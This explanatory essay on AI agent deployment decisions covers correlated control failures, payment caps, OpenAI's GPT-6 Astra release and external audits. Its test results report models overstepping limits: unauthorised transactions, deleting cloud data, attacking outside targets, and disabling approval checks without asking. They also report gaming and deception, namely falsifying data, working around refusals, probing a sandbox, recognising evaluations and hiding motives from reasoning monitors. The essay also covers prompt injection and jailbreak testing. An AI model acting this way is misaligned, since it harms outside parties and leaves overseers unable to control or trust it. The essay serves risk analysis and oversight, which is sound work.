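A company that searches its logs may find something it then has to report, and limiting liability addresses this problem. The deadlines in the table start only when the company discovers the incident or becomes aware of it. Even if a false police tip counted as a reportable incident, no deadline would have started during the 72 days before Anthropic found it, and a company that never searched its logs might never have faced a deadline.

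## Deciding whether to deploy: what the controls achieve together and what they leave open

After the fraud, the invoice company has to decide whether its assistant may pay suppliers again. The company now has access limits, filters, a gate, a monitor and an emergency plan. The decision depends on the *residual risk*, the expected harm that remains with every control in place. The company can't work out this risk from each control's separate score alone, because the risk also depends on whether the controls miss the same actions.

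### What a second reviewer adds

If two controls fail independently, their miss rates multiply. A gate that misses 10% of bad actions and a monitor that misses 20% would together miss 2%. The counts from Anthropic's experiment with paid testers allow a direct check, because a person and auto mode each judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
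| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers missed 86.4% of the commands and auto mode missed 11.0%. 110 commands (10.4%) got past both, compared with about 100 (9.5%) if their mistakes had been independent. Adding a tester to auto mode raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%, less than the 90.5% expected from independent mistakes.

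The shortfall is only about ten commands, but testers were least useful on the commands that needed a second check. They refused 14.6% of the commands that auto mode also blocked and only 5.2% of those it allowed. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in 200 such experiments.

The correct calculation multiplies the first control's miss rate by the second control's miss rate *on what the first let through*:

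$$P(\text{both miss}) = m_1 \times m_{2\mid 1} = 0.110 \times 0.948 \approx 0.104$$

To estimate $m_{2\mid 1}$, a company has to run both controls on the same planted cases and record the results case by case, because it can't estimate this value from two percentages measured in separate tests.

A clerk who checks the actions the gate allows would probably do worse than the testers did. With the gate's 17% miss rate, only about one in 59,000 of those actions would be out of bounds, and people are bad at spotting things that almost never appear. Adding controls also adds false alarms. Three controls that each wrongly block 0.4% of harmless actions would block up to 1,200 of them a day at the invoice company, compared with 400 for one control.

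### Why controls miss the same actions

Controls often rely on the same information. If a request doesn't state its limits, the gate, the monitor and the clerk must all infer them, and all may do so incorrectly. Controls may also use the same model, or models from one developer that miss similar problems. Some actions bypass every control, as happened on some paths in the coverage tests described earlier.

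A small calculation shows how much a shared gap matters. Suppose a share *h* of bad actions is invisible to every control, and each of *k* controls independently misses a share *m′* of the rest. Then

$$P(\text{all miss}) = h + (1-h)\,(m')^{k}$$

If three independent controls each miss 10% of bad actions, together they miss 0.1%, or about four a year at the invoice company. If each control still misses 10% overall but 2% of bad actions are invisible to all three, together they miss about 2.05%, or 75 a year. Adding a fourth control with the same miss rate and blind spot would lower this only to 2.00%, so the company would do better to find out how those actions escape the controls and close that gap.

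Training can overlap with other controls too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports simulated office tasks designed to tempt a model into mistakes. Without a written policy on when to ask for confirmation, GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests, and Astra did so in 6.8%. Adding the policy cut Sol's rate by about four-fifths, to 7.4%, but cut Astra's by only just over a third, to 4.3%. Better training had apparently already removed many of the mistakes that the policy prevents.

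Attackers make the dependence worse because they search for a gap and then reuse it. The security firm Gray Swan tested Astra with planted instructions and estimated that 8.5% of attacks would succeed within 15 attempts, down from 27.0% for Sol. In OpenAI's own tests, which used different attacks, Astra resisted 99.79% of single attempts. A per-attempt rate is a poor guide to the risk from an attacker who can keep trying. A technique that works on one company's agent may also work on thousands of others running the same model.

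Developers can reduce the overlap. For biological misuse, OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two make different mistakes. Controls of different kinds overlap even less. A note planted in an email might deceive both the assistant and a monitor that reads the same email, but a payment ceiling would still apply because it doesn't depend on what the email says.

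Treating related checks as independent can also overstate danger. Kaptein and colleagues propose that each rule in a gate should report the probability $\pi_j$ that an action breaks it, and that the gate should combine the results as

$$v = 1-\prod_j (1-\pi_j)$$

Ten rules that each give a probability of 5% produce a combined score of 40%. If the same unfamiliar email address triggered all ten, the true probability may be close to 5%, and the gate will stop many harmless messages.

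### A €500 cap and a €50,000 cap

The gate in the invoice example lets through 1.7 bad actions a day on average. Make the pessimistic assumption that each of them is a payment to a thief, as large as the payment system allows. If *n* is the number of bad actions a day, *m* the miss rate and *C* the cap on a single payment, then

$$\text{average daily loss} \le n\,m\,C$$

| | 1.7 misses a day | 0.85 misses a day |
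|---|---|---|
| Cap of €50,000 | €85,000 | €42,500 |
| Cap of €500 | €850 | €425 |

The company can lower the cap in an afternoon and divide the bound by 100, whereas halving the miss rate can take months and only halves the bound. The cap's effect also doesn't weaken as attackers improve. Since 1.7 is an average, the company also needs a ceiling on each day's total to limit its worst day.

Under the lower cap of €500, a clerk would have to release most payments, because a typical invoice is for €4,200. Some kinds of harm also have no useful cap. The company can limit the assistant to one email an hour, but one email is enough to leak a contract.

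A common way to waste a safety improvement is to loosen another control in response. Suppose the engineers halve the gate's miss rate and the finance manager, reassured, raises the cap from €500 to €50,000. By the same arithmetic, the bound rises from €850 to €42,500, so the company could lose 50 times as much despite the better gate.

### What the miss rates leave out

Even with perfectly measured miss rates, the decision to deploy also depends on how much harm each miss could cause. An assistant that misfiles one email in 1,000 is tolerable, but a model that helps someone shut down a power grid once in 1,000 attempts is not. It also matters whether the harm can be reversed, since the company can sometimes get a payment back but can't undo the leak of a contract.

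The people who benefit may also differ from those who bear the losses. If the assistant pays a thief, the invoice company can weigh its loss against the clerks' time that the assistant saved, but the supplier waits three weeks for the money and gets nothing in return. In the 2026 evaluation incidents, the organisations whose systems the models entered had not agreed to take part in any test. A developer can't justify such harm simply by showing that its own benefits were larger.

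The benefits of deploying a system also need to be compared with those of the alternatives, which usually include simpler or more limited automation. Ordinary software can match invoices to orders without a model, and an assistant that prepares payments for a clerk to send might provide most of the savings of one that sends them itself.

Finally, the risk estimate has to be based on the controls that will actually run. A developer may switch off filters for an evaluation, and a company may loosen a gate after complaints. An agent can also weaken a control. In one simulated task, a user asked GPT-6 Astra to set up a helper that would run every hour and fix failing tests. According to OpenAI, Astra gave the helper access to every available action across three connected systems and turned off approval of individual actions, without asking first.

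Theft is more serious still, because stolen weights, like published ones, come without any gate, filter or monitor. The developer of a very capable model therefore has to ask how likely someone is to obtain it without runtime controls, and how bad the outcome would be.

### Four weeks from warning to release

OpenAI faced these questions with GPT-6 Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced OpenAI's conclusion, reached the night before, that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber ability in the model. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including training. It confirmed the "Critical" rating on 1 September and released the model on 3 September.

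The rating comes from the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for dangerous capabilities. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws unaided, as described earlier, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

Experts at OpenAI tested this by giving Astra a goal and the target's source code, with no hints. Astra broke into a browser in 29 hours, but the experts later found that this copy lacked some of the official release's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to that release. It also gained control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours. Irregular, an outside security lab, reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34, but it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two sets of results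 don't agree completely, so the rating was partly a cautious judgement.

The framework allows the release of a model rated Critical but requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI considered two ways Astra could cause severe cyber harm: a criminal could misuse it, or the model could take unauthorised action on its own. For misuse, the company worked through scenarios such as a self-spreading attack on widely used software and an intrusion into the financial system costing billions of dollars. Its Safety Advisory Group based its recommendation partly on an internal report, of which only a summary is public. The company's leadership then decided the safeguards were sufficient.

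OpenAI said the safeguards had to "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Neither the announcement nor the public summary attaches a probability to that phrase. Outsiders can examine the evidence but can't check it against a stated limit.

### How good the evidence was

The evidence that the standard safeguards limit misuse is fairly strong. Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that asked for a working demonstration of how to exploit a flaw when it had standard safeguards, and 92% under Daybreak Blue, the access programme for vetted defenders. The standard version therefore withholds most of this ability from people who ask for it directly.

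Attackers won't ask directly, so OpenAI also tested for jailbreaks. Four private red-teaming firms, which could see the stage at which each request was blocked, found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's own automated searches found ways to get help with developing exploits, and the company added protections against them. The protections make misuse harder and more expensive, but the tests don't show that no usable jailbreak remains. The 92% figure shows what a thief would gain from a vetted account, so OpenAI requires individual users of Daybreak Blue to turn on extra account security.

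The evidence that Astra will not misbehave by itself is more mixed:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Kept looking for a way around a warning or an access refusal | 64% | 19% |
| Seriously misaligned actions in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |
| Falsified data in Apollo Research's simulated research task | 36 of 100 runs | 17 of 10,000 runs |
| Attacked outside targets in AISI's simulation, internet use not mentioned | Not reported | 60 of 499 runs |
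| Same simulation, internet use more explicitly forbidden | Not reported | 2 of 500 runs |

Astra did better than Sol wherever both have a result, but the remaining failures still matter at scale. There were 34 flags in 54,218 tasks, or about one in 1,600, so a million similar tasks would produce more than 600. These flags covered actions a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. OpenAI warns that internal coding tasks differ from outside use, so the count is a rough guide at most.

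AISI tested Astra in a simulation that copied the conditions of the summer's incidents. In some runs, Astra wrote malicious code for an open-source project and invented identities to get it accepted. One clearer sentence about the internet in the instructions cut the share of such runs from 12% to 0.4%. That is a large gain for very little work, but it also means that Astra's behaviour depended heavily on how carefully the instructions were written. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, so AISI does not know how often it would do the same to real targets.

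Apollo Research had access to Astra for three days. At the highest reasoning effort, Astra mentioned being evaluated in about half of its samples, and Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. This objection applies less to OpenAI's coding simulation, where Astra voiced suspicion of being tested in 9.6% of tasks. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model voiced suspicion, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than the other model.

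Much of this evidence shares a weakness with the monitor that OpenAI added for outside use. The monitor reads Astra's reasoning along with its actions, and OpenAI also relied on the reasoning to label misbehaviour in the simulation. Astra reveals less in its reasoning than Sol did. A model that left its bad motives out of its reasoning would look better aligned in the simulation and be harder to catch after release.

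The monitor also runs alongside the agent rather than checking each action before it happens, so harm can occur before it intervenes. Its coverage depends on how a customer connects to the model. For some requests through OpenAI's programming interface, the monitor can send an alert but cannot link the steps of a task together or pause the task. A company that builds its agent on such requests needs its own way to stop the agent.

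Transformer, a publication about AI policy, called the release irresponsible because OpenAI presented Astra as the world's most aligned model while knowing that the most important evidence for this was questionable. It quoted Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who was "deeply worried" that monitorability was declining and saw no good substitute for it. When the possible harm includes an attack on critical infrastructure, the developer has to justify releasing the model, so weak or missing evidence of alignment counts against release even though it does not show that the model is misaligned.

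OpenAI had good reasons to want defenders to have the model early, but those reasons support access for vetted defenders more directly than access for everyone. A developer can also offer a weaker model first while it studies the stronger one. OpenAI had such a model in GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model that it released on 22 September and rated "High" rather than Critical. Offering GPT-6 Sol first would not have been safer in every respect, since it drew 42 serious flags in 50,319 tasks in a similar simulation, a slightly higher rate than Astra's. However, it could do less damage with each mistake.

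Overall, OpenAI made a better case that it had limited misuse than that it knew how Astra would behave on its own.

### Fixing the failures that people have seen

OpenAI argues that models should be released in steps because no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do. After problems with its long-running model in the spring, OpenAI argued that limited, monitored use had revealed them while the company could still pause access and correct them. More months of laboratory testing might have missed them, because the people who wrote the tests had not yet seen a model behave that way.

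The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for pausing the model, which had searched for an hour for a way out of its sandbox, and for publishing what happened. In Mowshowitz's view, however, the new safeguards mostly caught such attempts without removing the motive. Learning from deployment can work if a developer uses each failure to find the underlying problem, but Mowshowitz wrote that a developer who patches one symptom after another is sitting on a "time bomb".

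A method that I. J. Good published in 1953, building on Alan Turing's wartime work, can help to tell these situations apart. The number of incident types that have appeared exactly once is roughly the number of incidents of new types to expect in the next period of equal use. If a trial produces 40 incidents and ten types appear only once, engineers who perfectly fix every type they have seen should still expect about ten incidents in the next period. Replaying the old incidents would show a 100% improvement, although the actual rate would have fallen by about 75%. Patching achieves very little if almost every incident is the first of its type.

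The method assumes that the model and its uses stay the same, which is seldom true for long. More capable models fail in new ways. Someone also has to decide what counts as one type of failure. A patch can fix a narrow type, such as "splits a password to get past a scanner", but a broad one, such as "works around refusals", may need retraining.

The same dispute arose over Astra. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, Sol attacked the surrounding infrastructure in more than half of the runs and Astra never did. Transformer reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the incident, thought a fall from a high rate to almost zero on specific behaviours looked like "whack-a-mole" rather than a cure for the underlying drives.

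OpenAI replies that it did not build training exercises to match that test, although it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. It also wrote two further tests after Astra's training had finished. In one, Sol tried to get around a refusal by Auto-review in 5% of runs and Astra never did. The other produced the fall from 64% to 19% in the table above. These results are hard to explain if Astra had learned only to avoid one particular trap. But 19% is still a high rate of working around barriers, and the dangerous behaviour appeared again in AISI's simulation under slightly different circumstances. The training seems to have partly carried over to new situations.

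For a company deciding on a release, the dispute is about whether the next unseen failure will be small enough to learn from. OpenAI's long-running model leaked a training trick, and a company can learn from a mistake on that scale without much harm. If the first failure of a new type could disable a hospital, the company cannot safely learn from it.

### Alignment first, monitoring second

Despite this dispute, OpenAI and Mowshowitz both accept monitoring as one layer of protection. OpenAI describes the model's own alignment as the main protection against misaligned behaviour in a large release and states that there is "no substitute" for it. Monitoring adds a second layer and shows developers more of what models do. OpenAI says it wants future models to behave well enough never to trigger these safeguards. Mowshowitz accepts this arrangement for a model that is plausibly aligned, but disagrees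 with OpenAI about whether the models in question were aligned enough.

This order makes sense because a monitor has to catch nearly every serious attempt, and a model that keeps trying gets many chances. If each attempt has a 95% chance of being caught, the chance of catching all of 20 independent attempts is about 36%. If better alignment cut the 20 attempts to one, that chance would rise to 95% with the same monitor. Alignment also limits harm in places the monitor doesn't cover.

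It is much harder to verify that a model is aligned than that a payment limit works. Developers can't determine a model's intentions by inspecting it, so they have to infer them from its behaviour in tests and in use. Runtime controls supply some of that evidence and limit the damage if the inference is wrong. They also protect against ordinary mistakes and stolen credentials, which would remain a problem even if the model's intentions were perfectly good.

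The invoice company can choose among models but, unlike OpenAI, can't retrain one. The protection it can improve is its own runtime controls, and it should set them as if the model were somewhat less aligned than the developer reports.

A company can also limit development according to how well it can monitor its models. At Astra's launch, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, promised that the company would hold back scaling if its ability to monitor models fell below a certain level. Transformer pointed out that if Astra had not already reached this level, it was unclear what the level was. Until OpenAI publishes a threshold and a way to measure it, outsiders can't tell whether the company is keeping its promise.

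### Limits on capability

Another response to uncertain safeguards is to limit model capabilities until the safeguards improve. On 23 November, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki had proposed limits for the whole industry, with perplexity as the shared measure. A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called on AI companies to agree on limits and to require safeguards before each increase in capability, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

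Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of *N* tokens it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. If the model gives every correct token a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10. A better model might give each one in eight, for a perplexity of 8. The appeal is that a developer can measure it early, before it has trained the model to act as an agent.

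Perplexity alone would be a poor basis for a limit. It depends on the test text and on how the model splits that text into tokens, so a company could make a model look weaker than it is unless all companies agreed on both. A limit could also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text. Two models with the same perplexity could then differ greatly in their ability to break into a computer.

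A limit on perplexity could still be useful alongside other measures. OpenAI's research on monitorability found that as models became better at predicting text, they also became better at reasoning without writing it down. A limit might therefore slow the loss of readable reasoning, even if it did little to limit hacking skills directly.

Capability limits help in cases that runtime controls can't cover, such as theft, because a weaker model can do less harm if stolen. But they also give up some benefits, and they work only if the leading companies join and can check on one another. Nobody can set a limit on how well a model predicts text that separates safe models from dangerous ones, so the requirement to show better safeguards before each increase in capability may matter more than the exact limit.

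### Auditors from outside

For Astra, OpenAI wrote the framework, ran most of the tests and decided the result was good enough. AISI, Apollo and other outside groups contributed evidence, but the company's leadership decided whether to release it. An outside auditor could reduce this conflict of interest.

The White House accord of September 2026 takes a step in that direction. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. On 3 December the companies and the government's AI task force set the first dates. Each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an external auditor by 31 December (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*),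 but there is no penalty for missing the date.

According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), control standards and board reviews are due in January. The companies will therefore hire their auditors before there is an agreed standard to audit against. This needn't be a serious problem if the auditors spend the first weeks learning how the systems work, but an early certificate of good practice would mean little.

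Audits are most useful for factual questions, such as whether every agent session reaches the monitor, whether an alert at three in the morning wakes someone, and whether the safeguards described in the safety report are still on six months later. The October review of OpenAI's internal monitoring found gaps of this kind. Auditors need access to logs and staff, enough time, and permission to publish findings that the company dislikes. Apollo's three days with Astra were enough to run some tests but hardly enough to investigate the results.

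Auditors can't settle how much risk is acceptable, particularly when people outside the company bear it. If the company chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. Under a voluntary accord, a company could receive a critical report and release the model anyway, though outsiders would at least see that choice if the report were public.

### A procedure that can end in "no"

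Kaptein and colleagues treat the governance of agents as a problem of getting the most useful work out of them while keeping expected violations within a fixed budget. Their formula captures an important point, since blocking everything would meet any budget but produce nothing. In its basic form it counts every violation equally, though, so a company also needs a separate rule for outcomes it could not survive or repair. The order of the steps then matters:

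1. For each tool, write down the maximum completed effect if every filter, gate, monitor and reviewer fails and only hard limits remain. If that outcome is unacceptable, tighten the limits or withhold the tool.
2. Find out who would bear the harm and whether anyone could repair it. Where outsiders would bear it, set a stricter limit than the company would accept for itself.
3. Estimate the residual risk from tests that run all the controls on the same cases. Use the upper end of the plausible range.
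4. Compare the tool with its best alternatives, including an assistant that only prepares the work.
5. Check who can switch each control off, and what would happen if someone did.
6. Choose an option and an end date. A new model, tool or permission ends the approval early.

For the payment tool, suppose 1% of the company's 1,560 yearly invoices are fraudulent and 5% of those get past the automated controls. A clerk's check takes five minutes, costs €2.50 and catches 90% of the frauds those controls miss. Suppose also 40% of invoices are for €500 or less and average €300, so the others average €6,800.

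| Option | Largest payment without a person | Clerks' time per year | Expected fraud loss per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant pays everything | €50,000 | €0 | €3,280 | €3,280 |
| Assistant pays up to €500; clerks send the rest | €500 | €2,340 | €410 | €2,750 |
| No payment tool; clerks send every payment | €0 | €3,900 | €330 | €4,230 |

The middle option costs least on these assumptions, but the ranking depends on the share of frauds that the clerk catches after the software has missed them. If the clerk catches 50% of them instead of 90%, the middle option costs about €4,030 a year, and letting the assistant pay everything becomes the cheapest option on average. The company can learn this share only by testing the software and the clerk on the same cases, and the experiment with paid testers gives little reason to assume it is high.

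The first step prevents the company from deciding by the average alone. If losing €50,000 would leave it unable to pay wages, it should not let the assistant make all the payments, even if that saves money in most years. If even €500 payments to strangers were unacceptable, or the company couldn't enforce the cap in the payment system, it should withhold the payment tool and pay for the clerks' time.

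A developer that decides against full deployment can keep the model for internal use under strict controls, offer it only to vetted partners, release a weaker model, or stop training until its safeguards improve. Publishing the weights requires the strictest version of the first step, because none of the developer's runtime limits will still apply.

For the invoice company, the easiest tool to withhold from the assistant is the one that changes suppliers' bank details. If 20 suppliers change banks in a year, a €5 phone call for each costs €100 in total. Giving the assistant the tool would save at most that €100 a year, but an attacker who tricked the assistant once could redirect every later payment to a supplier. The company therefore has a clerk continue to handle these changes by phone.
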